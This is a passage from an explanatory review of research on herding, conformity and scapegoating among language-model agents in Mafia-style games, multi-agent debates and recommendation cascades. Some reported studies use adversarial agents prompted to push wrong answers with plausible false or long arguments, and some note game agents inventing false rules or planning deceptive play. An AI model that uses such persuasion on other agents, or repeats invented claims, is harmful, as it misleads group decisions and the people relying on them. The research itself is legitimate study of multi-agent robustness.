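Landslides became less accurate even though the ballots were no more herded than before, most likely because agents reacted as strongly as ever to statements that now contained less information. A mafia player who has copied the town's claims no longer stands out. Much of the talk was also about the first speaker, even though that player was chosen at random. Later statements named the first speaker 49% of the time under turn-taking, compared with 18% when statements were simultaneous.

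This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Huang and Xiao specified some of their other tests in advance, but they explored the landslides and the copying after the games, and they present these results as associations. They didn't ask each agent whom it suspected before it heard the others, so they can't show that any individual vote went against the voter's own evidence. Nearly all the players also ran on the same model.

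### An invented rule in Blood on the Clocktower

Transcripts can show how a copied reason passes from one agent to the next, which statistics of this kind can't. A few dozen games of Blood on the Clocktower that Claude models played in 2025 include good examples. In one game, an agent called Susan claimed to be the Investigator, a character who learns something about the evil team at the start, and said that Emily was evil. Emily's own ability had already proved that she was good. Emily replied that a real Investigator always receives true information about a player with her ability, even when poisoned.

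The game has no such rule, but three other good players gave it as their reason for voting to execute Susan. All three wrote that "Investigators get accurate info about Virgins even when poisoned" (Emily's character was the Virgin). None of them questioned the rule in their private reasoning either, so they weren't just being polite in public.

In another game, an agent reported that both of its neighbours were evil. The Demon, who leads the evil team and was one of those neighbours, objected that this was impossible with only two evil players. The objection was wrong, because the two could be sitting on either side of the same person. Instead of saying so, one agent replied with an irrelevant point about how other characters and poisoning affect such reports, and five more agents repeated it.

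An invented rule is a good marker for copying, because agents who reason separately are unlikely to invent the same rule in the same words. Emily's listeners had reason to trust her, since her loyalty was beyond doubt, but a loyal player can still get the rules wrong. The group was still right about the Demon in both games. Susan was the Demon in the first, and nobody accepted the Demon's argument in the second. A measure based only on votes would therefore count both games as successes. These examples were hand-picked, however, so they don't show how often agents repeat or reject a false rule.

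### Speaking order in other tasks

Early speakers also influence other agents in tasks other than Mafia and with models other than Claude Haiku. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) had teams of three agents debate 798 multiple-choice questions, mostly in science and mathematics. Each team had two agents running on a weaker model and one on a stronger model. The agents spoke in turn for four rounds, and the majority answer then became the team's answer. The researchers tested ten pairings of seven models, each with the stronger agent speaking first and then with it speaking last.

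Xu and colleagues measured influence on the questions where the two models gave different answers when asked alone and the debate settled on one of those answers. It settled on the stronger model's answer for 79.8% of these questions when that model spoke first and 58.8% when it spoke last. The teams' accuracy fell much less, from 68.8% to 66.4%. Both figures were above the 62.3% that the stronger model scored alone, so taking turns still helped in a task without hidden opponents.

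The order effect probably arises partly because the stronger agent, when it speaks last, has already heard two others who may agree. Reading order alone doesn't seem to explain the effect. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents wrote their answers independently and only the order of presentation varied, and the later answers had more influence. Speaking first therefore seems to be an advantage because the other agents write their answers in response.

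Xu and colleagues also tried to fix the problem without changing the speaking order. Prompting the stronger agent to be less agreeable when it spoke last raised its influence by 9.6 percentage points and the team's accuracy by 1.6 points. Giving the same prompt to the weaker agents lowered accuracy by 2.4 points. The method works only if someone knows beforehand which agent should be less agreeable, and nobody in the town knows this in Mafia.

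*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) used song recommendations to test whether an early lead can sustain itself through a long series of choices, which none of these debates shows. Agents saw a list of 48 new songs, chose four by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some saw how often earlier agents had recommended each song. A separate group did not see these counts, and it provides the independent baseline that the Mafia games lack. For each model, eight groups of 720 agents started from zero counts with the songs in random order, and another eight with the songs ranked by popularity.

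Groups that saw the counts ended up with different favourites, although they ran on the same model and chose from the same songs. In the ranked version, a song's share of recommendations among the first 30 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents correlated at 0.87 with its share among all later agents. Its correlation with the song's popularity in the independent group was only 0.67. Some of the 0.87 must reflect real appeal, since a song that attracts the first 30 agents will also attract others, but the early choices clearly influenced the later ones too.

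The design follows an older experiment in which people listened to unknown songs and could download them. In 15 of its 16 groups with visible counts, people's later choices moved back towards what independent listeners preferred. Hashemi and colleagues found no consistent movement of this kind across the 13 models they tested. The comparison with people is loose, because the agents read lyrics instead of hearing music. A recommendation also has no right answer, and the agents never exchanged arguments. Even so, the results give little reason to expect that a group of agents will correct a bad start just because more join in.

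### Simultaneous statements as a remedy

Simultaneous statements, the remedy that Huang and Xiao's games test, had been used before. *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (2025) describes the format under the name "simultaneous-talk" as a way to cancel the effect of speaking order, and takes it from ChatEval, a system in which agents debate the quality of a text. In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment on people, students made far fewer errors when they wrote down their own judgement first.

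Huang and Xiao report that speaking in turn and speaking simultaneously reached similar accuracy in ChatEval. Mafia may differ because some agents try to deceive the rest. When all players speak simultaneously, a mafia player must commit to a statement before it knows what the town will say. The random vote of Braverman and colleagues relies on simultaneous announcements for the same reason.

The benefit doesn't seem to come from the extra opportunity to think. Huang and Xiao replaced the public statement with a turn for private analysis in two sets of groups, and neither set became more accurate, although the two versions used different amounts of computation. The format also doesn't make the group less unanimous, since landslide votes were just as common, and it prevents copying only within the same day.

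It worked less well in large groups. In a 70-player game, the players write more than fits in a model's context window, the maximum text it can take in at once, so Huang and Xiao showed each agent a random sample of the day's statements. With six mafia among the 70 players, silent groups had a tilt of −0.07, about the same as a blind vote. Groups whose agents read eight statements a day scored −0.54, clearly worse than silence. Those whose agents read 12 scored −0.37, but that difference from silence could be due to chance.

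Reading only a sample of statements might by itself cause this in a group of any size. To test this, Huang and Xiao used the same sample sizes in games with 46 players, five of them mafia. Agents who read eight statements did better than silent ones by 0.23, and those who read 12 did better by 0.39. Neither gain is certain on its own, but the difference between 46 and 70 players is clear at both sample sizes. The difference is less secure for 12 statements, because it is no longer distinguishable from chance when the series of games compared are equally long.

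Eight statements also make up a smaller share of the discussion among 70 players (12%) than among 46 (18%). This probably doesn't fully explain the reversal, because 12 statements among 70 players make up 17% of the discussion and still gave a lower tilt than silence. Overlong transcripts don't explain it well either, because the votes were worst in the first ten days, when the transcripts were short. Each format had only one series of 40 games at 70 players, so the reversal might also be peculiar to those groups.

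With 100 players, transcripts grew too long even when agents read only samples of 20 statements. In one such game, a surviving agent's transcript had passed the limit of 200,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) by day 38. Reading every statement in a full game would have taken about 330,000 tokens.

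## Why an agent gives up its own view for the majority's

An agent that privately suspects Fay may still vote for Gus after most of the group has named him. Someone may have made a good argument against Gus. Even without one, the agent may take the number of accusers as a sign that they know something. It may also be trying to fit in. Or the group may not have influenced the vote at all, since a language model does not always give the same answer to the same question.

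An agent that changes its mind because of a good argument isn't herding, because the argument becomes part of its own evidence. An agent that trusts the number of accusers shows informational conformity, and one that goes along to fit in shows normative conformity. Researchers have mostly separated these causes with exam questions and made-up votes, where they can change one thing at a time.

### Answers that change without any influence

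*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents change their answers when nobody influences them. Five agents running on GPT-4o answered 4,900 multiple-choice exam questions. On 1,040 questions where they disagreed, each agent answered again in three separate runs: once after reconsidering alone, once after seeing the other agents' answers, and once after seeing both their answers and their reasoning. Every run started from the agent's original answer.

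Agents changed 37% of their answers after reconsidering alone and 47% after seeing the others' answers. Reconsidering alone serves as a control, like the unchanged reruns of Werewolf days.

Hao and colleagues count a switch as conformity only if the agent kept its answer when reconsidering alone but adopted another agent's answer after seeing what the others had chosen. By this measure, agents conformed on 960 of the 3,277 answers they had kept when alone, or 29%. They gave up another 487 only when they also saw the others' reasoning.

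| When the agent switched | Cases | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Only after seeing others' answers | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Only after seeing others' reasoning too | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |

The 29% could be too low because the rule excludes agents that would have changed their answer anyway, and some of them may still have taken their new answer from the others. It could also be too high because each run produced only one answer, so some agents that kept their answer when alone might have changed it on a second attempt.

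The wording of the request also affects how often a model changes its answer. On a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when the prompt asked it to answer again, and 16.7% when the prompt told it to reconsider. Models differ even more. When reconsidering alone, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%, so any comparison of how easily models conform needs to measure how often each one changes its answers without other agents.

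Following the others was not harmful on balance. After seeing the others' answers, agents with a wrong answer and at least one correct peer switched to the right answer about 33% of the time, while agents with a right answer switched to a wrong one about 24% of the time. Both figures are adjusted for how many others shared the agent's first answer. However, in half the cases where an agent was wrong and stayed wrong when alone, no other agent had the right answer either.

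The group's majority answer was right on 77.35% of all 4,900 questions whether the agents reconsidered alone or read one another's reasoning. Reading the reasoning corrected 107 group answers that were wrong when the agents reconsidered alone, but it also made 107 right answers wrong.

### Persuasion by good and bad arguments

An agent can also switch because of an argument that seems sound but isn't. Hao and colleagues tested this with a single peer that always gave a wrong answer, varying how the peer supported it. They used 500 cases based on questions where GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead, so the switching rates are far higher than in ordinary debate.

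| What the peer added to the wrong answer | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64% | 20% | 23% |
| A claim that it was correct | 65% | 24% | 38% |
| General text that solved nothing | 78% | 12% | 36% |
| A plausible but false argument about the question | 87% | 37% | 54% |

A false argument about the question itself misled all three models more often than general text did. Compared with a bare claim, general text made GPT-4o more likely to adopt the wrong answer but DeepSeek-V4-Flash less likely. The longer messages also had more content, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of length.

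In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) varied argument length more directly. One agent read the answers and reasons of five others, then decided alone. Some of the five were adversaries, prompted to argue for a particular wrong answer. When a single adversary's argument grew from one sentence to three paragraphs, the deciding agent's accuracy fell on most tasks. On questions about short passages that test for social stereotypes, the small model Qwen2.5 7B lost 3 to 4 percentage points. The larger Qwen2.5 14B lost about 10 points when the passage contained the answer, but very little when the correct answer was that nobody could know.

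Longer arguments can contain more invented detail, so length alone doesn't explain the effect. Still, a word limit on statements, like the 80 words in Huang and Xiao's Mafia games, probably reduces a talkative liar's advantage.

### Majority size and group labels

Deferring to a majority can be sound even without hearing its arguments. In the cascade example, each player's clue is right 60% of the time. If Ana's clue points to Fay but Ben and Carla have independently concluded that it is Gus, the odds are

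(60/40)² × 40/60 = 3/2

in favour of Gus, and Ana should change her mind. The calculation fails if Carla merely copied Ben, as in a cascade, or if both run on the same model and misread the same remark.

In Ko and colleagues' experiments, most models stayed accurate when one or two of their five peers were adversaries, but their accuracy fell sharply when three were. With five adversaries, Gemma 3 12B was right less than 10% of the time. OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, also did much worse with three adversaries. However, the deciding agent never gave its own answer first, and it was instructed to answer "based on the responses generated by other agents", so it may simply have been following instructions when it sided with the majority.

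*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested whether agents defer to a majority only because of its size or also because of who is in it. The study used 12 open-weight models on nine tasks, ranging from Asch's line judgements to exam questions and logic puzzles. Each model saw seven other participants give the same wrong answer. When nobody had a group label, the models switched from their own answer to the majority's in 13.3% of trials.

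The prompt then assigned the model to a "Group Blue" without explaining what the group was. Conformity rose to 16.4% when the seven others were also blue and fell to 4.2% when they were green. A colour is not evidence of who is right, so the models were not just weighing information. Labelling the others as AI systems or humans had a weaker effect. Conformity was 17.4% with an AI majority and 11.8% with a human majority, which was not clearly different from the 13.3% without labels.

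Like language-model agents, people conform more to a majority from their own group, but the effect is much stronger in people. Soffer and colleagues cite a 1990 experiment in which conformity was 58% when the majority came from the participant's own group, 8% when it came from another group, and 32% when there were no group labels.

Step-by-step reasoning reduced the models' conformity to an unlabelled majority from 13.3% to 6.7% and removed most of the difference between blue and green. This is more encouraging than the o4-mini result, though Ko and colleagues' instruction to rely on the other agents may explain the contrast. However, Soffer and colleagues cite another study in which reasoning made models less willing to accept a majority that was right.

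### Public and secret votes

*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) isolates the wish to fit in by using a vote with no right answer. The prompt tells the model that it is one of 20 people choosing whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. It gives the model a private preference, say for the apple, and says that the colleagues the model asked prefer the banana. The conditions differ in one sentence, which says either that the ballot is secret or that everyone will see the model's name and vote.

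Bito et al. treat a rise in conformity under a public ballot as normative, because making the vote public doesn't make the colleagues any better informed. With four colleagues, four of the six models conformed more under the public ballot: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 70B. GPT-5.1 hardly responded to the public ballot, but conformed much more when the prompt added that the vote would count in a performance review. A statement that the colleagues had seen the room, used to test informational conformity, made every model conform more except Llama 3.1 8B, which did not respond to any of the changes.

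The models could also learn from a transcript whom to follow. Bito and colleagues showed them records of past meetings in which others had backed a particular speaker, and four of the six models then agreed with that speaker more often. Three of the six also agreed more often with a stranger who wore the same colour shirt as the popular speaker, although one agreed less often and two never conformed in this test.

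All these results come from a single invented decision. Each condition was repeated 120 times, but most of the models ran at settings that make their answers nearly deterministic, so the repetition adds less certainty than it normally would. The prompt also gave the models their private preference, and a model may give up an assigned preference more easily than a conclusion it has reached from evidence.

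Bito et al. then examined the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B for signs that the two kinds of conformity work differently. A model processes text in a series of layers, each with its own pattern of numerical activity. At every layer, they recorded the activity just before the model answered, with and without the public ballot, and took the difference. They did the same for the statement that the colleagues had seen the room. The two differences pointed in different directions up to about layer 25 and became much more alike only in the last five layers, which prepare the output.

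This is weak evidence for two mechanisms. One sentence is about the secrecy of a ballot and the other is about a visit to a room, so the activity would probably differ even if neither sentence affected the vote. Bito and colleagues describe this analysis as ongoing.

### Early leads and large groups

Soffer and colleagues and Bito and colleagues both set the majority's view in advance. In the song experiment by Hashemi and colleagues, which follows an older study of people called Music Lab, earlier agents created the majority that later agents saw. The agents received no arguments and no reward for agreeing, so they most likely treated the visible counts as information.

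To compare models with people, Hashemi and colleagues calculated how far each group departed from independent judgement:

D = the sum, over all songs, of p × ln(p/q)

Here p is a song's share of the recommendations in a group that saw the counts, and q is its share among agents who did not see them. D is zero when the two sets of shares are identical. When songs appeared in random order with their counts, D averaged about nine times the human value across the 13 models. When the most popular songs also came first, it was about four times the human value.

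The models behind these averages differed widely. In the ranked version, GPT-5's value was close to the human one, while Gemma 3 4B's was more than eight times as high. In the random-order version, models that do not reason before answering departed 2.4 times as far from independent judgement as reasoning models did, and in the ranked version 3.2 times as far. Reasoning models were also more consistent from one group to the next. In the ranked version, the results of Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 varied slightly less between groups than people's did.

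However, reasoning did not reliably help groups recover from a bad start. When people in Music Lab saw only the counts, the correlation between their choices and the songs' independent popularity rose from 0.63 in the first half of the choices to 0.77 in the second. When the list was also ranked, the correlation rose from 0.58 to 0.66. For the models, the average change in the ranked version was close to zero.

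The counts influenced the agents partly by affecting which four songs they opened. When Hashemi and colleagues let agents open 12 songs, the groups stayed closer to independent judgement, though the main differences between models remained. Something similar could happen in Mafia if an early accusation makes everyone examine Gus's record and ignore Fay's.

Larger groups are not necessarily more easily swayed by chance events early on. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) simulates a game in which agents meet in random pairs and each chooses one of two words. They gain points if they match and lose points if they don't. They remember only their most recent meetings. To simulate very large groups, Flint and colleagues recorded how likely a model was to choose each word given every possible memory, then drew the agents'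 choices from those probabilities.

In small groups, early luck often decided which word everyone adopted. As groups grew, the same word won more often, until it won every time the group reached agreement. For GPT-4o and the pair "White" and "African", the share of simulations that settled on "African" rose from 63% to 100%. Groups sometimes settled on the word that agents had liked less at the start. Individual Llama 3.1 agents favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

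In Hashemi and colleagues' song experiment, groups of 720 agents still ended up with different favourites, probably because all agents saw the same running totals, so chance early choices influenced everyone. In Flint and colleagues' game, each agent knew only about its own meetings, and chance outcomes in different pairs tended to cancel out. Mafia is more like the song experiment, since everyone reads the same accusations and voting record. But a large group of agents running on one model could repeat the same mistake game after game, because a slight preference that they all share becomes more decisive as the group grows.

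### A reward for backing the winner

A voter can have a good reason to join the majority without believing that it is right. Alon, Babaioff and colleagues, in *Sequential Voting with Externalities*, model voters who want their favourite to win but also dislike having voted for the loser. Voters choose between A and B one at a time, in public, and each is equally likely to prefer either. Voting stops when one option leads by M votes. A voter's payoff is:

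- α if she votes for her favourite and it wins
- γ if she votes for the other option and that wins
- β if she votes for her favourite and it loses

with α greater than γ and γ greater than β. (She can also vote against her favourite and see it win, but that payoff does not affect the result below.)

In the only equilibrium where all voters follow the same rule and treat A and B alike, a voter supports her favourite as long as the other option's lead is no larger than k\*. This is the largest whole number k for which

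α/(k + 1) + kβ/(k + 1) > γ

If the other option leads by more than k\*, she votes for it, and so does everyone after her.

Take α = 10, γ = 5 and β = 1. The left side is 5.5 for k = 1, which is above 5, and 4 for k = 2, so k\* = 1. Suppose B leads by one vote and the next voter prefers A. If she votes for B, B leads by two, everyone after her votes for B, and she gets 5. If she votes for A, the vote is tied, and A and B are equally likely to be first to lead by two. Her expected payoff is ½ × 10 + ½ × 1 = 5.5, so she votes for A.

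Now suppose B leads by two. A vote for A would only cut the lead to one, and from there A has a 1 in 4 chance of reaching a two-vote lead before B does. Her expected payoff from voting for A is ¼ × 10 + ¾ × 1 = 3.25. Voting for B gives her 5, so she joins the majority against her own preference.

The formula does not include the winning margin M. Whether an option must lead by 10 votes or 1,000 to win, a lead of two decides the outcome, and on average only the first four voters express a real preference. Requiring a larger margin does not prevent this, because voters can see that an option will lose long before it formally does.

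### Does this carry over to Mafia?

Mafia doesn't directly reward voting with the majority, because a town player wins or loses with its side however it voted. But the published voting record may create an indirect reward. If Gus turns out to be mafia, the one player who tried to save him will look suspicious. A player who expects this has a reason to vote with the others, as does an agent whose prompt recommends agreeing to avoid attention.

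A blind vote usually eliminates an innocent player, so an agent that opposed it would usually be proved right once that player's side was revealed. Whether dissent attracts votes against the dissenter therefore depends on whether the other players judge it immediately or wait for the reveal. Researchers could test this by replaying a day with one agent's ballot changed and counting the votes against that agent the next day. Until someone does, the danger of dissenting alone in these games is a plausible assumption.

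A sounder reason to join a majority is to avoid wasting a vote. Suppose Ana suspects Fay most, has some doubts about Gus and trusts Dev. From the discussion, she expects the other six players to split evenly between Gus and Dev. If she voted for Fay, a random draw would decide between Gus and Dev, so she votes for Gus. She has used her own evidence well, even though her vote doesn't match her note and so looks like compliance. Voting together also protects the town against coordinated mafia votes.

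A test for herding should compare an agent's vote with its view of the players who had a realistic chance of being eliminated. *MafiaScope*'s private rankings would allow this comparison for votes that did not go to the voter's top suspect. If the voter ranked the player it voted for above the other leading candidate, the vote could be tactical. If it ranked that player lower, conformity would be a better explanation, although a random change of answer could produce the same vote.

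The exam experiments also differ from Mafia in who tries to mislead the group. In Mafia, the mafia are a minority. In Ko and colleagues' experiments, one or two adversaries among five did limited damage to most models unless the adversaries wrote at length. A false accusation becomes dangerous when town players repeat it, because later agents then see a majority that seems independent of the mafia.

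### Private ballots

If agents conform because others will see their votes, a secret ballot should reduce conformity. Bito and colleagues' fruit vote supports this for four models, and Deutsch and Gerard's students made fewer errors behind partitions than face to face. Neither experiment involved hidden opponents.

Huang and Xiao's simultaneous ballots stop agents from copying one another's votes on the same day, but agents may still expect the others to judge them when the votes are published. A fully secret ballot would remove that expectation, but it would also remove one of the town's few sources of evidence. Nobody could check who had voted to save a mafia member, and the mafia could vote together without leaving a record. The group might lose more from the missing evidence than it gained from more honest votes.

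A less drastic option than a secret ballot would be to publish the vote totals at once and the voters' names a day or two later. Its effect is hard to predict because the names would still come out. A fair test would compare groups using public, delayed and secret ballots with the same role assignments, and measure how accurate the eliminations are and how often votes match the agents' private rankings.

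Alon and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for caution, constructing cases where hiding the votes makes the outcome worse. Voters in these cases are rewarded for backing the winner and are slightly more likely to prefer B. In a simultaneous vote, everyone expects B to win and votes for it, even if most of the actual voters prefer A. In a public vote taken in turn, at least the first voter is sincere, and the rest follow. With three voters and almost evenly divided preferences, the public vote picks the majority's preference about 75% of the time, compared with about half the time for the simultaneous vote. These cases depend on the reward for backing the winner and become rare as the number of voters grows, so they are a weak objection to secret ballots in Mafia.

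Telling agents to think independently is simpler than changing the ballot, but it did not detectably improve accuracy when Hao and colleagues tried it on the 20% of cases where agents seemed most likely to switch answers. The agents adopted fewer wrong answers from the others and also fewer right ones. A similar instruction raised accuracy by almost 15 percentage points in the cases most at risk when the researchers gave it only to agents they already knew were right. A group playing Mafia could not target the instruction this way because it doesn't know which agents are right.

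### A dissenting ally

One truthful companion cut the errors of Asch's students to a quarter. Soffer and colleagues repeated the test by adding a participant who gave the right answer, and varied whether this ally and the wrong majority belonged to the model's own group. The table gives the percentage of trials in which models adopted the majority's answer, averaged over all the kinds of group label:

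| Wrong majority | No ally | Ally from the model's own group | Ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| Other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

An ally who gave the correct answer made no clear difference when it belonged to the same group as the majority. When the majority shared the model's group and the ally did not, the model conformed to the wrong majority more than it did with no ally. The ally reduced conformity only when it shared the model's group and the majority did not. With step-by-step reasoning, the harmful effect disappeared but the helpful one remained, lowering conformity from 5.6% to 3.9%.

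Experiments without group labels have had conflicting results on whether correct answers from others reduce conformity. Soffer and colleagues cite one on visual tasks, where even a small share of correct answers reduced it, and another on multiple-choice questions, where one correct ally increased it in most of the models tested.

Researchers can supply an ally in these tests because they know the right answer. In Mafia, they could instruct one agent to oppose every emerging majority, but that agent would also defend mafia members whenever the majority was right. The other players could not tell whether it was loyal, and a mafia player could imitate it to protect a partner. An ally who can prove its loyalty would avoid this problem. Emily could prove hers in the Blood on the Clocktower game, but her group also believed the rule she had invented.

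## How an innocent player becomes the group's target

Before a majority can form against Gus, something has to single him out. When there is little evidence, that may be his name, or the fact that he spoke first, kept quiet, disagreed or sounded unlike the others. Voting against him for such a feature is scapegoating only if the feature is not evidence of guilt. Most researchers who report these effects call them bias or faulty reasoning rather than scapegoating.

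### Speaking first, or not having spoken yet

The effect of speaking first is the easiest to judge, because the first speaker in Huang and Xiao's turn-taking games was chosen at random. Groups eliminated the day's first speaker 1.66 times as often as they would have if position made no difference (95% interval 1.58 to 1.73). On a first day with 16 players, each player would have a 1/16, or 6.3%, chance of elimination if position had no effect. At the average ratio, the first speaker's chance rises to 10.4%, which leaves 6.0% for each of the other 15.

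The ratio was 1.72 among town players and 1.25 among mafia members. One possible reason is that mafia members can join in against a town player who speaks first but will hold back when the first speaker is a partner. In silent games, only 0.61% of mafia ballots went to a partner, compared with 16.1% expected by chance.

Huang and Xiao call the first-speaker result an association. But a draw decided who spoke first, so first speakers should not differ systematically from other players, and speaking first probably does attract votes. This may be because later speakers can respond to the first speaker's statement, or because the first speaker has nothing to respond to and so may say something vaguer or more aggressive. Researchers could separate these explanations by replaying a day with the same statement placed first in some runs and fifth in others.

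Speaking first was more dangerous for the town than for the mafia. One reason to watch the first speaker closely is that a mafia member who speaks first can't yet copy the town's claims. If groups had been exploiting this, speaking first should have been more dangerous for the mafia.

Carrot-Parsnip is a very simple game with five players, one of whom is a hidden opponent. The players take turns speaking for three rounds and then vote, and anyone with at least three votes is eliminated. In early tests, models strongly suspected whoever was due to speak last in the first round because that player "hasn't said anything yet", even though the player had not had a chance to speak. The problem seemed to go away once the game's designer forbade the models to reason about players whose turn had not come.

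Perhaps players in both games become targets because they stand out. The first speaker is briefly the only player who has spoken, and the last is briefly the only one who hasn't.

### Looking guilty

Odd behaviour is harder to dismiss, because a player with something to hide has more chances to make a mistake. *Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) separated looking guilty from being a werewolf by adding a Jester, who won only by being voted out. The other nine players were two werewolves, six villagers and a doctor who could protect one player each night. Players bid for the right to speak, voted and gave their reasons in public, heard the accused players' defences, and voted again. Eliminating a player required votes from more than half of the living players. If the group voted out the Jester, everyone else lost, including the werewolves. The prompts for all the other roles warned that a suspicious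 player might be the Jester.

GPT-4.1 mostly failed to act on the warning. In 13 of the 20 main games where it played every role, the group eliminated the Jester on the first day with the werewolves' help. This happened in seven of the ten games where the Jester had no notes from earlier games and six of the ten where it had them. A group choosing at random would eliminate the Jester about one time in ten. A group that had narrowed its suspects down to the Jester and the two werewolves, but couldn't tell them apart, would eliminate the Jester one time in three.

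Werewolves running on DeepSeek-V3.1 voted for the Jester on the first day in 20 to 30% of games, and those running on Llama-3.3-70B in 30 to 40%. The ranking of the models is uncertain because each set-up had only ten games. The result for GPT-4.1 is more reliable because Mittal repeated the experiment with about 30 games per set-up and randomly assigned roles. In the games where the Jester had notes, the werewolves mistakenly voted for the Jester on the first day 93% of the time.

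The villagers' suspicions had some basis. After every statement, the other players rated how suspicious it seemed on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was between 0.65 and 0.81 for werewolves and the Jester, and between 0.22 and 0.51 for villagers and the doctor. Suspicious behaviour was good evidence in a game with only two sides, but less reliable when a Jester was trying to look guilty. When Mittal replaced the Jester with an ordinary villager, GPT-4.1's villagers won all 11 games, compared with 35% of the matching games with a Jester.

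The werewolves have less excuse than the villagers for voting against a player who looks guilty, because they know who their partner is. Any other suspicious player must be either the Jester or an innocent villager, and voting for that player risks losing the game at once.

Mittal argues that the werewolves could not have recognised the Jester. A separate model read the transcripts and identified the Jester's role correctly 25.1% of the time, which Mittal compares with a chance rate of 25% because there were four roles. That comparison is doubtful because only one player in ten was the Jester, so a judge guessing in proportion to how common each role was would label any given player the Jester about 10% of the time. The transcripts may therefore have contained some clue to the role. In any case, the werewolves only needed to avoid helping to eliminate a suspicious player who wasn't their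 partner.

The Jester invites votes, so it is not a typical scapegoat. These games show how strongly a player who acts guilty attracts votes from GPT-4.1, but not how often ordinary villagers are targeted because they seem guilty.

The notes that the Jesters passed on to later games list what the models thought would look guilty. GPT-4.1 advised accusing several players in quick succession to seem erratic. DeepSeek-V3.1 advised imitating a werewolf in 71% of its 52 notes. Its Jester won seven of ten games with notes and three of ten without. How much the Jester talked had almost no correlation with whether it won.

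### Disagreeing with the group

One of DeepSeek-V3.1's notes recommends voting for someone other than the main suspect in order to look like a werewolf. The model evidently expected other players to treat a dissenting vote as a sign of guilt, but the note doesn't show how they responded.

Whether dissent is a sign of guilt depends on how likely the group's accusation is to be correct. Suppose sixteen players, three of them mafia, are about to eliminate Gus, and Fay objects. Town players object to 20% of eliminations. Mafia members object 90% of the time when the target is a partner, but only 5% of the time when the target is town, since eliminating a town player usually helps them.

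If the group has no real evidence against Gus and Fay is mafia, he is one of her two partners with a probability of 2/15. The probability that she objects is then

2/15 × 0.90 + 13/15 × 0.05 = 0.16

A town player would object slightly more often, so Fay's objection is weak evidence that she is innocent. Now suppose the evidence against Gus is strong enough that, if Fay is mafia, there is an even chance that he is her partner. She would then object 47.5% of the time, more than twice as often as a town player, and the group would be right to suspect her.

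A group that overrates its case against Gus will therefore also misjudge anyone who defends him. Herding can make a second innocent player a suspect, even when every player reasons correctly about what defending Gus would mean if the accusation were sound.

### Sounding different

Models have recognisable writing styles, and a group that runs mostly on one model may distrust a player that runs on another. Carrot-Parsnip raised this possibility about a tournament in which Grok 4.1 Fast was good at finding the hidden opponent. In most of Grok's games on the majority side, four Grok players faced an opponent running on another model. The player with the different model was always guilty in those games, so Grok might have been detecting an unfamiliar style instead of deception.

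The game's designer tested this with four Grok players and one player running on Claude Haiku 3, an older and weaker model. In half of the 100 games, Haiku was the hidden opponent. In the other half, there was no opponent and the group won by eliminating nobody. The players knew only that both versions were equally likely. The published counts add up to 49 games for each version:

| Outcome | Haiku was the opponent | No opponent |
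|---|---|---|
| Haiku eliminated | 23 | 5 |
| A Grok player eliminated | 2 | 0 |
| Nobody eliminated | 24 | 44 |

Grok players eliminated Haiku more than four times as often when it was guilty as when it was innocent, so they were responding mainly to what it did in the guilty role. But Haiku was also the victim of all five wrongful eliminations in the games without an opponent. If each player had been equally likely to be the victim, the chance of this would be 1 in 3,125. Something about Haiku, whether its style or its weaker play, put it at risk when it was innocent.

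The experiment does not include the case that matters most for scapegoating, in which Haiku is innocent and one of the Grok players is the opponent. Only that case would show whether the group picks the outsider over the guilty player.

Murphy (2026) also found a preference for one's own kind in *Agent Island*, a game in which players vote one another out until two are left and the eliminated players choose the winner. When the two finalists came from different companies, voters were 8.3 percentage points more likely to choose a finalist from their own model's company (95% interval 4.7 to 11.8), after adjusting for how popular each company's models were. The preference was 15.7 points for finalists from OpenAI. The estimates for Google, xAI and Anthropic were 10.4, 7.5 and 3.7 points, and chance could explain each of them.

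Players in *Agent Island* had anonymous names, so voters could not tell from a name which company had made a player's model. They may have recognised a familiar style, or models from one company may find the same arguments convincing. These votes also reward a player instead of removing one. If the same preference affected eliminations, a player whose model came from a different company than everyone else's would be more likely to be voted out, but Murphy's result doesn't establish that.

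### Labels and names

Explicit labels can have a much larger effect than style. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) put 9 to 25 agents from three to five model families into cooperative games. In one game, Exclusion, agents vote repeatedly on which player to remove. There are no hidden opponents and no right answer, and the whole group succeeds if it shrinks to a set size in time. Each round, every agent also sends its vote and a short message to two players of its choice.

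Del Giudice and colleagues recorded how often the recipients voted the same way in the next round, and used these agreements to sort the agents into clusters. They scored how well the clusters matched the model families, with 0 meaning no relation and 1 a perfect match. In Exclusion, the scores rose from between 0.02 and 0.08 when agents saw no labels to between 0.55 and 0.76 when agents saw everyone's model family.

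When the labels were shuffled, so that each agent saw false families for itself and the others, scores measured against the false families were still between 0.55 and 0.69. Colour names also produced clusters, so a meaningless label was enough to affect voting, as with the colour groups of Soffer and colleagues. The models predicted messages from their own family slightly better than others, with or without labels, but their votes followed the labels.

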